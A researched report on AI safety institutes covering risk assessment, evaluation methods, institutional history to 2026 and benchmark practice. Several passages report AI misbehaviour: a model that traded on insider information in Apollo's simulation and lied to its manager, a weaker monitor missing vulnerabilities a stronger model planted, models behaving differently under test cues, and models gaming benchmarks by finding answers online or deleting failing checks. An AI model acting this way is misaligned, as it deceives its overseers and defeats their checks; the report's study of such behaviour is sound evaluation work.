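# AI safety institutes and how they assess the probability and impact of AI risks

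## What a safety institute is and what assessing a risk involves

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. An international network of these institutes (the Network), founded a year later, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain's institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. The UK government founded it because, according to *Introducing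 the AI Safety Institute*, a government cannot act responsibly on such a new and fast-moving technology without its own technical expertise. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement.

Governments are therefore the main audience. The AI Security Institute informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries about emerging capabilities and risks, and it tests leading models before companies release them, so the companies get advice too. The American institute's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carries the name that the institute took in October 2026. It describes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and joint work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments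 and the intelligence agencies. Advice is as far as it goes in Britain. When the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out its approach to evaluations, it called itself a secondary check and not a regulator, left release decisions to the companies, and declined to designate any system as "safe". (The European Union's AI Office, also in the Network, can fine companies.)

### Risk, and what people confuse with it

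*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at the Bletchley summit, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Comparing two risks requires considering both. For example, thousands of fraudsters may use a model every day to write better scam emails, so harm is close to certain, but each instance is modest. The same model might one day help somebody make a pathogen that spreads, which is far less likely but could kill a great many people.

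A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm. Giving an AI agent (a system that uses tools and acts with little supervision) the password to a bank's payment system is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely the agent is to misuse the password and how much money it could move. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* distinguishes hazards from incidents, in which somebody has come to harm.

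Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well. It is the easiest of these things to measure, and people often mistake it for risk. Current models can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot an experiment. How much this adds to the danger of a biological attack remains substantially uncertain, because making such a weapon involves practical barriers that chatbots don't remove. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* draws this point from the same survey.

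The estimate itself is also uncertain. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 test tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%. Using four times as many tasks would halve the interval's width. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network's name since December 2025) asks evaluators to report such intervals in its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). But the interval covers only the chance variation that comes from sampling tasks of this kind. It doesn't show whether real computer networks resemble the tasks, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't settle that. Wide uncertainty also doesn't necessarily mean high risk. If an assessor puts the chance of a harm somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20, the range mainly reflects how little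 is known about it.

### A case of misuse, link by link

A threat model is an evaluator's written description of who attacks, whom they attack and by which steps. For example, a person with little training might ask an AI model for help breaking into a hospital's network, locking the patient records and demanding a ransom. For this to cause damage, the model must be able to help, the attacker must want to use it, the safeguards must fail, the attack must work, and the hospital must suffer from it.

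Institutes can test whether the model can help by running an evaluation, which is a planned test that yields evidence about a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. For example, an evaluation might give a model fifty faulty programs and count the flaws it finds. Before the Bletchley summit, UK AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into stages and each stage into tasks, then scored language models on each task against expert performance. They concluded that there might be a limited number of tasks in which the models of 2023 could make a novice more capable or faster. This conclusion relied on the judgement of cyber experts, and nobody had measured how novices performed without a model.

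Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. If 30 of 100 novices finish a task with a model and 25 of 100 finish it with a search engine, the uplift is 5 percentage points. Attributing all 30 successes to the model would overstate its contribution sixfold. Uplift can also be negative. The AI Safety Institute found that models and web search often gave users broadly the same information, and that models sometimes helped more by coaching and troubleshooting. It also found that models were wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off.

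A capability score also depends on elicitation, which means prompting, equipping and tuning a model so that the test shows what it can do. An evaluator might give a model a command line and clearer instructions before concluding that it can't scan a network. The score will be too low if the evaluator does too little of this, and too high if they tune the set-up on the questions used for the final score. Scores go out of date too. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, language models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

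Whether an attacker wants to use a model depends on how many people have the motive, whether they trust the model, and what else they could use. Testing the model cannot establish this, so the evidence has to come from police and intelligence work, records of past attacks, or the judgement of people familiar with such attackers.

Safeguards, the measures that stop a model or its users from causing harm, can be tested in a laboratory. Testers try to get past them and record how much effort it takes. In 2023, UK AISI and the company Faculty AI used basic prompting to get immediate help from a model with a dual-use task (one with both harmless and harmful applications). More sophisticated jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat safeguards, took a couple of hours and were within reach of fairly unskilled people. Getting past a safeguard proves that it can fail, but an unsuccessful attempt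 is much weaker evidence that it works because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws. These tests also don't show how long a real criminal would keep trying.

Researchers can partly measure whether the attack works by staging an imitation of it. The research organisation METR told an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered as the target. In one run the agent researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up the email account to send it from. Agents have improved a great deal since that 2023 test, but it illustrates how an attack can fail at a routine step that a quiz about hacking would not include. A real hospital may also present obstacles that an imitation lacks, such as staff who notice something odd.

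The amount of damage depends almost entirely on conditions outside the laboratory, such as whether the hospital kept backups, how long the wards have to turn patients away and whether another hospital nearby can take them. Model tests are still relevant, because a more capable model may increase the damage by letting one attacker hit many hospitals at once. But this last link determines most of the severity half of the definition, and the institutes' best-developed methods mainly address the links before it. If any link is missing, harm can't occur by this route. Putting a number on the whole route requires a quantitative risk model.

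### When the model acts beyond its instructions

Some harms can occur without an attacker. For the Bletchley summit, Apollo Research built a text simulation in which a language model managed a stock portfolio for a fictional company. The simulation made the model aware that insider trading is illegal. One simulated employee then warned that the company might go bankrupt, and another passed on a tip about a coming merger. The model bought the stock 70% of the time, and it frequently lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information.

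Here the model's propensity replaces the attacker's motive in the chain. Propensity is how often the model behaves in a given way when it is free to do otherwise. The 70% figure is a propensity measured in one scenario. Capability still comes first, since the model has to be able to place the trade and write a plausible denial. A laboratory can measure both capability and propensity.

Risk also depends on the setting in which the model is used. Bengio and colleagues name three features that matter: how critical the surrounding systems are, what access the model has to the outside world, and which actions it may take. A trading agent that needs a human signature on each order can do little harm by itself. The firm that installs the agent decides whether to require that signature, often after testing has ended.

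Oversight also has to miss the act. Redwood Research, another partner in the summit demonstrations, had a weaker model inspect code in which a stronger model had deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The weaker model missed them about half the time. This test measured one kind of oversight in a toy environment, not how closely a busy compliance department reads its alerts. Finally, the damage depends on the size of the trades and who was on the other side of them.

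UK AISI warned that the insider-trading demonstration supported no conclusion about how likely such behaviour is in real use, and the warning applies to propensity figures in general. A single successful attack in a test shows that a model can carry out that attack, but a rate of misbehaviour depends on the circumstances of the test. Here those were the pressure, the tip and the private notepad in which the model reasoned, and nobody knows how often agents in real use encounter similar circumstances. Models may also behave differently when cues in the prompt suggest a test, and a model that never mentions the test may still be responding to those cues.

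### Whether a test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A multiple-choice virology quiz, for example, may reward a model for ruling out implausible answers when the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could fix a failed experiment. External validity is whether a result holds outside the test. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

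A test can measure a model's knowledge of chemistry accurately and still be a poor guide to what people can do with the product built on it. One reason, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), is that a large share of evaluation research has tested models, while users interact with systems, which are applications built on top of models. A filter or a search tool in the application can change the result in either direction.

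### The Network's statement of November 2024

The institutes have agreed in outline on what a good assessment looks like. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), dated 20 November of that year, lists six aspects:

- Actionable: the assessment directly informs measures in proportion to the risk, for instance by comparing an estimate with a tolerance level set in advance.
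- Transparent: assessors disclose methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrets allow.
- Comprehensive: assessors use a variety of methods, connect their findings to a broad range of real harms, and consider what happens when very many people adopt a system.
- Multistakeholder: engineers and mathematicians work with social scientists and specialists in the risk at hand, and people whom the risk may affect have a say.
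- Iterative: assessors repeat the work at regular intervals, before release and after it.
- Reproducible: the documentation allows an outside evaluator to repeat the assessment and check it.

The statement's most demanding requirement, listed under "comprehensive", is that estimates be "evidence-based, falsifiable and balanced". An estimate is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be wrong. Almost no observation could disprove "This model could help criminals", but a test could disprove "Novices with this model will complete twice as many steps of the task as novices with a search engine".

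The statement calls for such estimates but prescribes no method for computing a probability, no minimum evidence requirement and no rule for combining the steps in a chain of events. It leaves each member free to conduct and adapt its own assessments. Two institutes could therefore both follow the statement, with one reporting a percentage and the other reporting "limited uplift".

Making tests transparent and reproducible can also make them less secure. In 2024 UK AISI kept the details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise suggests keeping test questions or answers private, because a model trained on them may score higher than its abilities warrant. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

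### The kinds of evidence

Since no single method reaches every link, institutes and the researchers around them combine several.

| Kind of evidence | What assessors do | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Put fixed tasks to a model and let a program or another model score the answers | What the model can do |
| Simulated networks and long tasks | Give an agent tools and a goal inside a closed imitation of a real environment | Whether it can carry an attack through |
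| Experiments with people | Compare participants who have the model with participants who have only ordinary tools | Uplift |
| Safeguard tests | Try to get past refusals and filters, and record the effort | Whether safeguards fail |
| Tests of unintended behaviour | Give a model the chance to depart from its instructions and count how often it does | Propensity |
| Observation of systems in use | Collect usage data and reports of incidents after release | Motives, completed attacks and actual damage |
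| Expert judgement and quantitative risk models | Estimate the links that no test reaches and combine them with those that tests do reach | Probability and severity of the harm as a whole |
| Safety cases | Build a structured argument from the evidence | Whether a system is acceptably safe in a given use |

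## How the institutes have developed since 2023

### From a taskforce to two institutes

Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in April 2023 with an initial budget of £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted Britain to become the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. On 26 October 2023 he announced a permanent institute, arguing that AI companies could not "mark their own homework", so somebody independent had to examine their models. The institute opened on 2 November, during the Bletchley summit, under Ian Hogarth, who had led the taskforce.

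The American government announced its own institute at about the same time, just after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that NIST formally established it in February 2024, so accounts of its age differ by a few months. Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser to Biden, became its head, and NIST assembled a consortium of more than 200 organisations to contribute to its work. The institute received $10 million in March 2024.

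Neither institute could order a company to hand over a model, and access was inconsistent at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that many AI companies had not let the institutes test their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to settle on common rules. That month the two governments agreed to develop tests together.

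The institutes' access to models improved over the summer. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving the American institute (US AISI) access to new models before and after release. Jackson noted that these memoranda were not legally binding. Most testing by the two institutes still depends on voluntary arrangements.

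### Seoul and the founding of the Network

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the European Union and ten countries agreed to form a network of institutes. Japan had already opened one in February. Singapore turned an existing research centre into its institute in May, and the EU founded its AI Office. South Korea and Canada followed in November 2024, when the Network first met and issued its joint statement on risk assessment. By then Kenya had joined as the only African member. Germany and Italy had signed up in Seoul but have no seats of their own.

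The Network has no authority over its members or over companies. Members use it to run joint testing exercises and write shared guidance on testing.

### What the new names changed

In February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Peter Kyle, then Britain's science and technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers concluded that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. At a summit in Paris the same month, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety.

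The British institute still tested frontier models after the change, and despite its new name, its research still went beyond security in the narrow sense. It later published work on political persuasion by chatbots and on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support.

In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. FedScoop, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, interpreted the new name as a shift from safety towards rapid development, but found the main job largely unchanged. The centre would still evaluate models, negotiate voluntary agreements and act as the industry's main contact in government. It would also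 guard American technology against what the Commerce Department considered burdensome regulation by foreign governments, which was a new task.

In May 2026, NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of its consortium. The group had grown to about 280 members, but NIST had published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium now has six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security.

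The Network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and UK AISI became its coordinator. By then, neither of the two founding institutes had the word in its name.

In late September 2026 President Donald Trump directed the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes at length, applies the new term to exactly the technologies that the old statutory definition covered. So in October CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the American body's third name. The name can mislead, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, and the centre tests the same kinds of model as before. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*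 treated the change as one of language.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The group has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how AI companies report breaches. Because these subjects overlap heavily with the centre's own work, the force may matter more to the centre than Trump's other step that autumn.

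### Who hosts UK AISI now

In July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the AI Security Institute since its founding. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, moves responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, and Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* confirms this. Sources disagree about where the institute now sits, largely because its home page still carried the old department's name in October. Some accounts name the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that contains core parts of the Cabinet Office. This report follows the fact sheet because it is the official record.

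### The ten members compared

| Member | Founded | Host body | Latest budget or staff figure | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | About £66 million a year | Tests by voluntary agreement |
| United States | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10 million a year | Tests by voluntary agreement |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff | Research and advice |
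| European Union (AI Office) | May 2024 | European Commission's technology department | — | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine providers |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | Research and advice |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10 to 20 billion won a year (tentative); at least 30 staff | Research and advice |
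| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | Research and advice |
| France | January 2025 | Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise | — | Research and advice |
| Australia | November 2025 (announced) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years | Research and advice |
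| Kenya | No details announced | — | — | — |

The figures are only roughly comparable. Some are plans from an institute's first year, and a body inside a university can use staff and computers that don't appear in its own budget. Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year and Australia's about A$7.5 million.

Australia has made its Office of AI, which is in a different department from the safety institute, responsible for writing AI rules. The office opened in July 2026 and will design and legislate a national AI standard, including mandatory requirements for large data centres, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*.

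India has an institute but is not among the Network's listed members. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced it on 30 January 2025. It uses a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities and companies carry out projects with a central body. After consulting industry and civil society in October 2024, the ministry decided to focus on setting standards and identifying risks instead of regulating. The institute's initial funding may come from the 20 crore rupees (200 million) that India's national AI programme has reserved for safety and trust. Unlike the British institute's mission, its announced mission emphasises Indian datasets and the country's social and linguistic diversity.

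### Voluntary access and legal power

UK AISI relies on companies to provide their models voluntarily. It has no legal power to compel them, and only Parliament could create one. The memoranda behind the American tests are also voluntary. A voluntary agreement can give testers more than a law would, such as early versions of a model or help from the company's engineers, but the company decides how much to provide and when.

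The EU's AI Office operates under a statute, the AI Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce it against companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself and call for corrective measures when a company breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

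These powers depend on the European market. A company that sells a model in Europe has to answer the AI Office's questions about it, but the office has much less power over a model that the company offers only to a few organisations in another country. Legal power therefore doesn't guarantee a regulator time with a model before anybody else can use it, which is what UK AISI values most.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

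Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to a limited group of approved American organisations. UK AISI did not get to test it beforehand. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reports that this was the first time that had happened with an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

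Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He argued that good relations with the companies allowed the institute to test models "that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

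On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Politico's sources were anonymous, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

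Accounts differ on whether the request was the reason Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. LBC said it was, in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Mint wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, and Bloomberg had earlier reported that the company gave no explanation. According to Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's report, Anthropic announced that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access to domestic and international partners. This makes a connection likely but does not prove it.

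It is also unclear whether the policy was new. The American official described it as the rule for every new frontier model, while Business Standard called it a change. Both could be right if American agencies had usually finished their reviews early enough for British testers to test the models before release. That would also explain how UK AISI was able to test GPT-6 Astra.

The White House reversed the restriction after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, lobbied against it, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed by LBC. The next day, in his Imperial College London speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British government had worked for weeks with Washington and the companies to keep pre-release access to the most powerful models, according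 to extracts from the speech in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

However, Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, so it is unclear from his statement whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked about access to frontier AI systems, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome would be.

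December brought firmer evidence that OpenAI's models were reaching the institute again. UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated corporate network, as The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*.

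Commentators often put the length of the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report of its reversal. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days.

### How the United States tests models before release

American arrangements remain voluntary, and several agencies now share responsibility for them. CAISI inherited the practice of making agreements with developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a separate voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models in August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which made the request about British testers, also has a say in who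 receives a model and when.

At the end of September, leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump in which they agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary too, and it gives the auditing role to outside firms rather than to CAISI.

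CAISSI has also begun to address accidents that can happen during testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten recommended practices that CAISSI issued on 16 October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks through its operator's limits. The agencies advise developers, for example, to restrict an agent's network access to a short list of approved addresses, and to restart a training run after an incident only if senior managers accept the risk. They also ask companies to report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI, but reporting is voluntary.

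### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint about UK AISI is that it relies on companies' goodwill, and the autumn dispute strengthened that complaint. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. They recommend that it put more effort into work that needs no company's permission, such as helping British testing firms grow or studying ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

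British governments have so far preferred cooperation to early legislation, arguing that a law might slow the industry and soon become obsolete. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves note that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release under the voluntary system, which gives companies a reason to keep taking part. A British law would help most against a company that refused to cooperate for commercial reasons. It would have helped less in September 2026, when the pressure came from the companies' own government and a legal duty in Britain would have subjected them to conflicting demands.

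Critics also consider most of the institutes too small for their task, and their usual example is the American one. Its allocation is $10 million a year, the same as in March 2024, and Congress cut funds when the Biden administration asked for more. The American budget is about one-eighth of the British one, according to an Associated Press report in Head Topics, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. *ΗΠΑ*, from the Greek site Reporter.gr, reports that the British government allotted its institute £240 million in 2025 and gives the annual figure as £66 million.

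Partners make up for part of the American shortfall. Scale AI worked with CAISSI on a 600-question chemistry test and ran it on about 30 frontier models, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. But a public body that relies on companies for its tests and political support is less independent of them. Even the British institute, the best-funded of its kind in the world, was denied access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, like everyone else outside the United States.

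The institutes' exposure to political pressure is harder to measure. The Associated Press found that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. A director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees, out of deference to the industry, could soften or suppress findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

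Supporters of the arrangement reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that Trump has commissioned from his scientific advisers. Nobody has shown that an official altered a finding, but outsiders can't check whether this has happened while the centre's reports remain unpublished. The Network, however, asks for transparency in its joint statement.

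British criticism centres on the disruption caused by reorganisation. Hogarth, who now chairs UK AISI, warned after the July reorganisation that civil servants leave when governments rearrange departments at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Such departures would be especially damaging to UK AISI because it pays less than the companies it examines. The government answers that the move puts AI at the centre of power, with a minister who attends cabinet and an AI taskforce beside the prime minister.

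Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it asked to meet the institute's staff in July, as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then offered a date during a parliamentary recess, when the committee's members were unavailable.

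## Automated tests of what a model can do

An institute can test a model by giving it a fixed set of questions and using software to score the answers. Such tests are easy to repeat and to apply to many models, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects them to be among the first that a new evaluator runs. In July 2026, the Network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators, who test models that somebody else built, and it assumes that they will use existing benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

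The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices that CAISI released as a draft in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

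### Deciding what to measure

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could help someone with a little training fix a failed chemical synthesis. The evaluator first writes down why the institute wants to know. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute advises evaluators to ask which decision a result will inform and which results would change that decision. Here the decision might be whether to pay for an experiment with human participants.

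The evaluator next defines the construct, the specific ability that the test should measure. "Finding the cause of a failed synthesis in a written laboratory record, and proposing a correction" is precise enough to test, whereas "knowledge of chemistry" is too broad. The evaluator also notes what the construct leaves out, such as skill with glassware, and scores the diagnosis and the correction separately, because a single score would not show which of them the model got wrong.

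Mistakes in deciding what to measure are hard to fix later. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, applied the NIST draft to language models that recommend homes, looking for racial steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) concludes that the highest-stakes decisions are about what to measure and why, because a well-executed evaluation can still miss the harms that matter most. NFHA was campaigning for mandatory discrimination tests, but its point applies equally to chemistry.

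The evaluator then surveys the public benchmarks, reads some of their questions and records what each one is meant to measure. A set of multiple-choice questions from textbooks would be a poor match for the chemistry example, because a real user would have no list of answers to choose from. The evaluator could reject it, or keep it as indirect evidence and use a threat model and specialists' help to explain the connection. The evaluator might also reject a benchmark because it has too few questions, its questions are too similar, or nearly every model passes or fails them all. A human baseline helps the evaluator interpret the scores, since 10% is impressive if experienced chemists score 8%.

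Finally, the evaluator sets a protocol that specifies which questions to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. The Network wants all the models being compared to be scored the same way. The prompts may differ between models if the aim is to find out the best each model can do.

### Elicitation

Tests run with default settings often understate what a model can do. A model may refuse a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one, misunderstand the required answer format, or stop reasoning too early. A determined attacker would work around these problems, so an evaluator assessing misuse has to do so as well.

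The simplest method is to rewrite the instructions, by hand or with another language model. The evaluator can also raise the reasoning effort, the amount of working a model does before it answers. This generally improves performance at a higher cost, and the gain can be especially large in advanced mathematics. If refusals are the obstacle, the evaluator may test a version without safeguards or use jailbreaks, and should then report doing so and describe the effect.

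A model's result also depends on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. If a model solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts, its average score is 20%. It will pass 87% of the time if one success in nine attempts is enough, but only 2% of the time if most of the nine must succeed. Requiring only one success suits an attacker who can easily see whether an answer works, as when a password opens a file. The average is more relevant to a novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

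Evaluators sometimes use elicitation to measure how a model performs in ordinary use, rather than the most it can do. To find out how a customer service chatbot will perform, for example, they should reproduce the prompts and tasks that its customers will give it.

Tuning prompts too much on the test questions overstates a capability. For example, an evaluator might try 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 60%, on the same 50 questions. If chance affects each prompt independently, the best one will score about 73%. Reporting that score would overstate the model's success rate by about 13 percentage points.

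The Network describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to divide the questions into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished

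Setting questions aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 200 questions leaves about 50 for the final score, and if the model answers 60% of those correctly, the 95% confidence interval extends almost 14 percentage points either way. The percentages used to split the questions are only a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can tune on a much smaller share of them.

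The evaluator should record each change to the prompt or settings, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including the settings they discarded. Readers can then see how many prompts the evaluator tried before the final one. The record should also cover the reasoning effort, the provider that ran the model, the state of the safeguards and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests.

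### Running the test and checking the grader

UK AISI's open-source tool Inspect automates much of the routine work. It sends the questions to the model, handles errors and logs the exchanges, and it includes many public benchmarks. Moonshot, a tool from Singapore, does a similar job. Both let evaluators keep the parts of a test in separate modules, so they can replace the model or the grader without rewriting the rest.

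The Network advises evaluators to start with small runs and to read transcripts, particularly those of failures. An average score can hide a simple fault. For example, a grading program that looks for the answer on the last line will mark a correct answer wrong if the model adds a polite closing sentence. Models also exploit loopholes to score without solving the task, such as by searching for the answers online or deleting a check that their code fails. Evaluators can cut off internet access, isolate the test environment and use another model to scan the transcripts for cheating.

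Some providers run a compressed version of a model that performs worse than the original, which can also distort test results. Evaluators can catch this by comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. The problem of models recognising a test and changing their behaviour belongs under tests of unintended behaviour.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but written answers are harder because two correct explanations of a failed synthesis may share few words. Language models are the best software for recognising that such answers mean the same thing, so evaluators often use one as the grader and give it a rubric, a marking scheme that specialists help to write. Because the grader can make mistakes, the Network asks evaluators to compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

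A small sample of answers marked by humans can also correct the score. Suppose the grader passes 70% of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers, it passes 70 while human experts pass 62, so its pass rate is 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 62%. If the grader and the experts disagree on 12 of the 100 answers, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 3.7 points, compared with 4.9 points using the 100 human marks alone. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and it is one of the techniques the Network suggests.

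These checks have mattered in practice. In its housing evaluation, NFHA needed manual audits to find invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. It also faced the risk that a provider would withdraw the grading model, which would break the whole set-up.

Answer keys can also be wrong. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers in computer science and policy describe using a customer service benchmark called τ-bench to test whether AI agents can tell when they are likely to fail. Some of the benchmark's grading was wrong, so agents that were confident and right looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, almost every agent's self-knowledge score rose.

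### How much a score varies by chance

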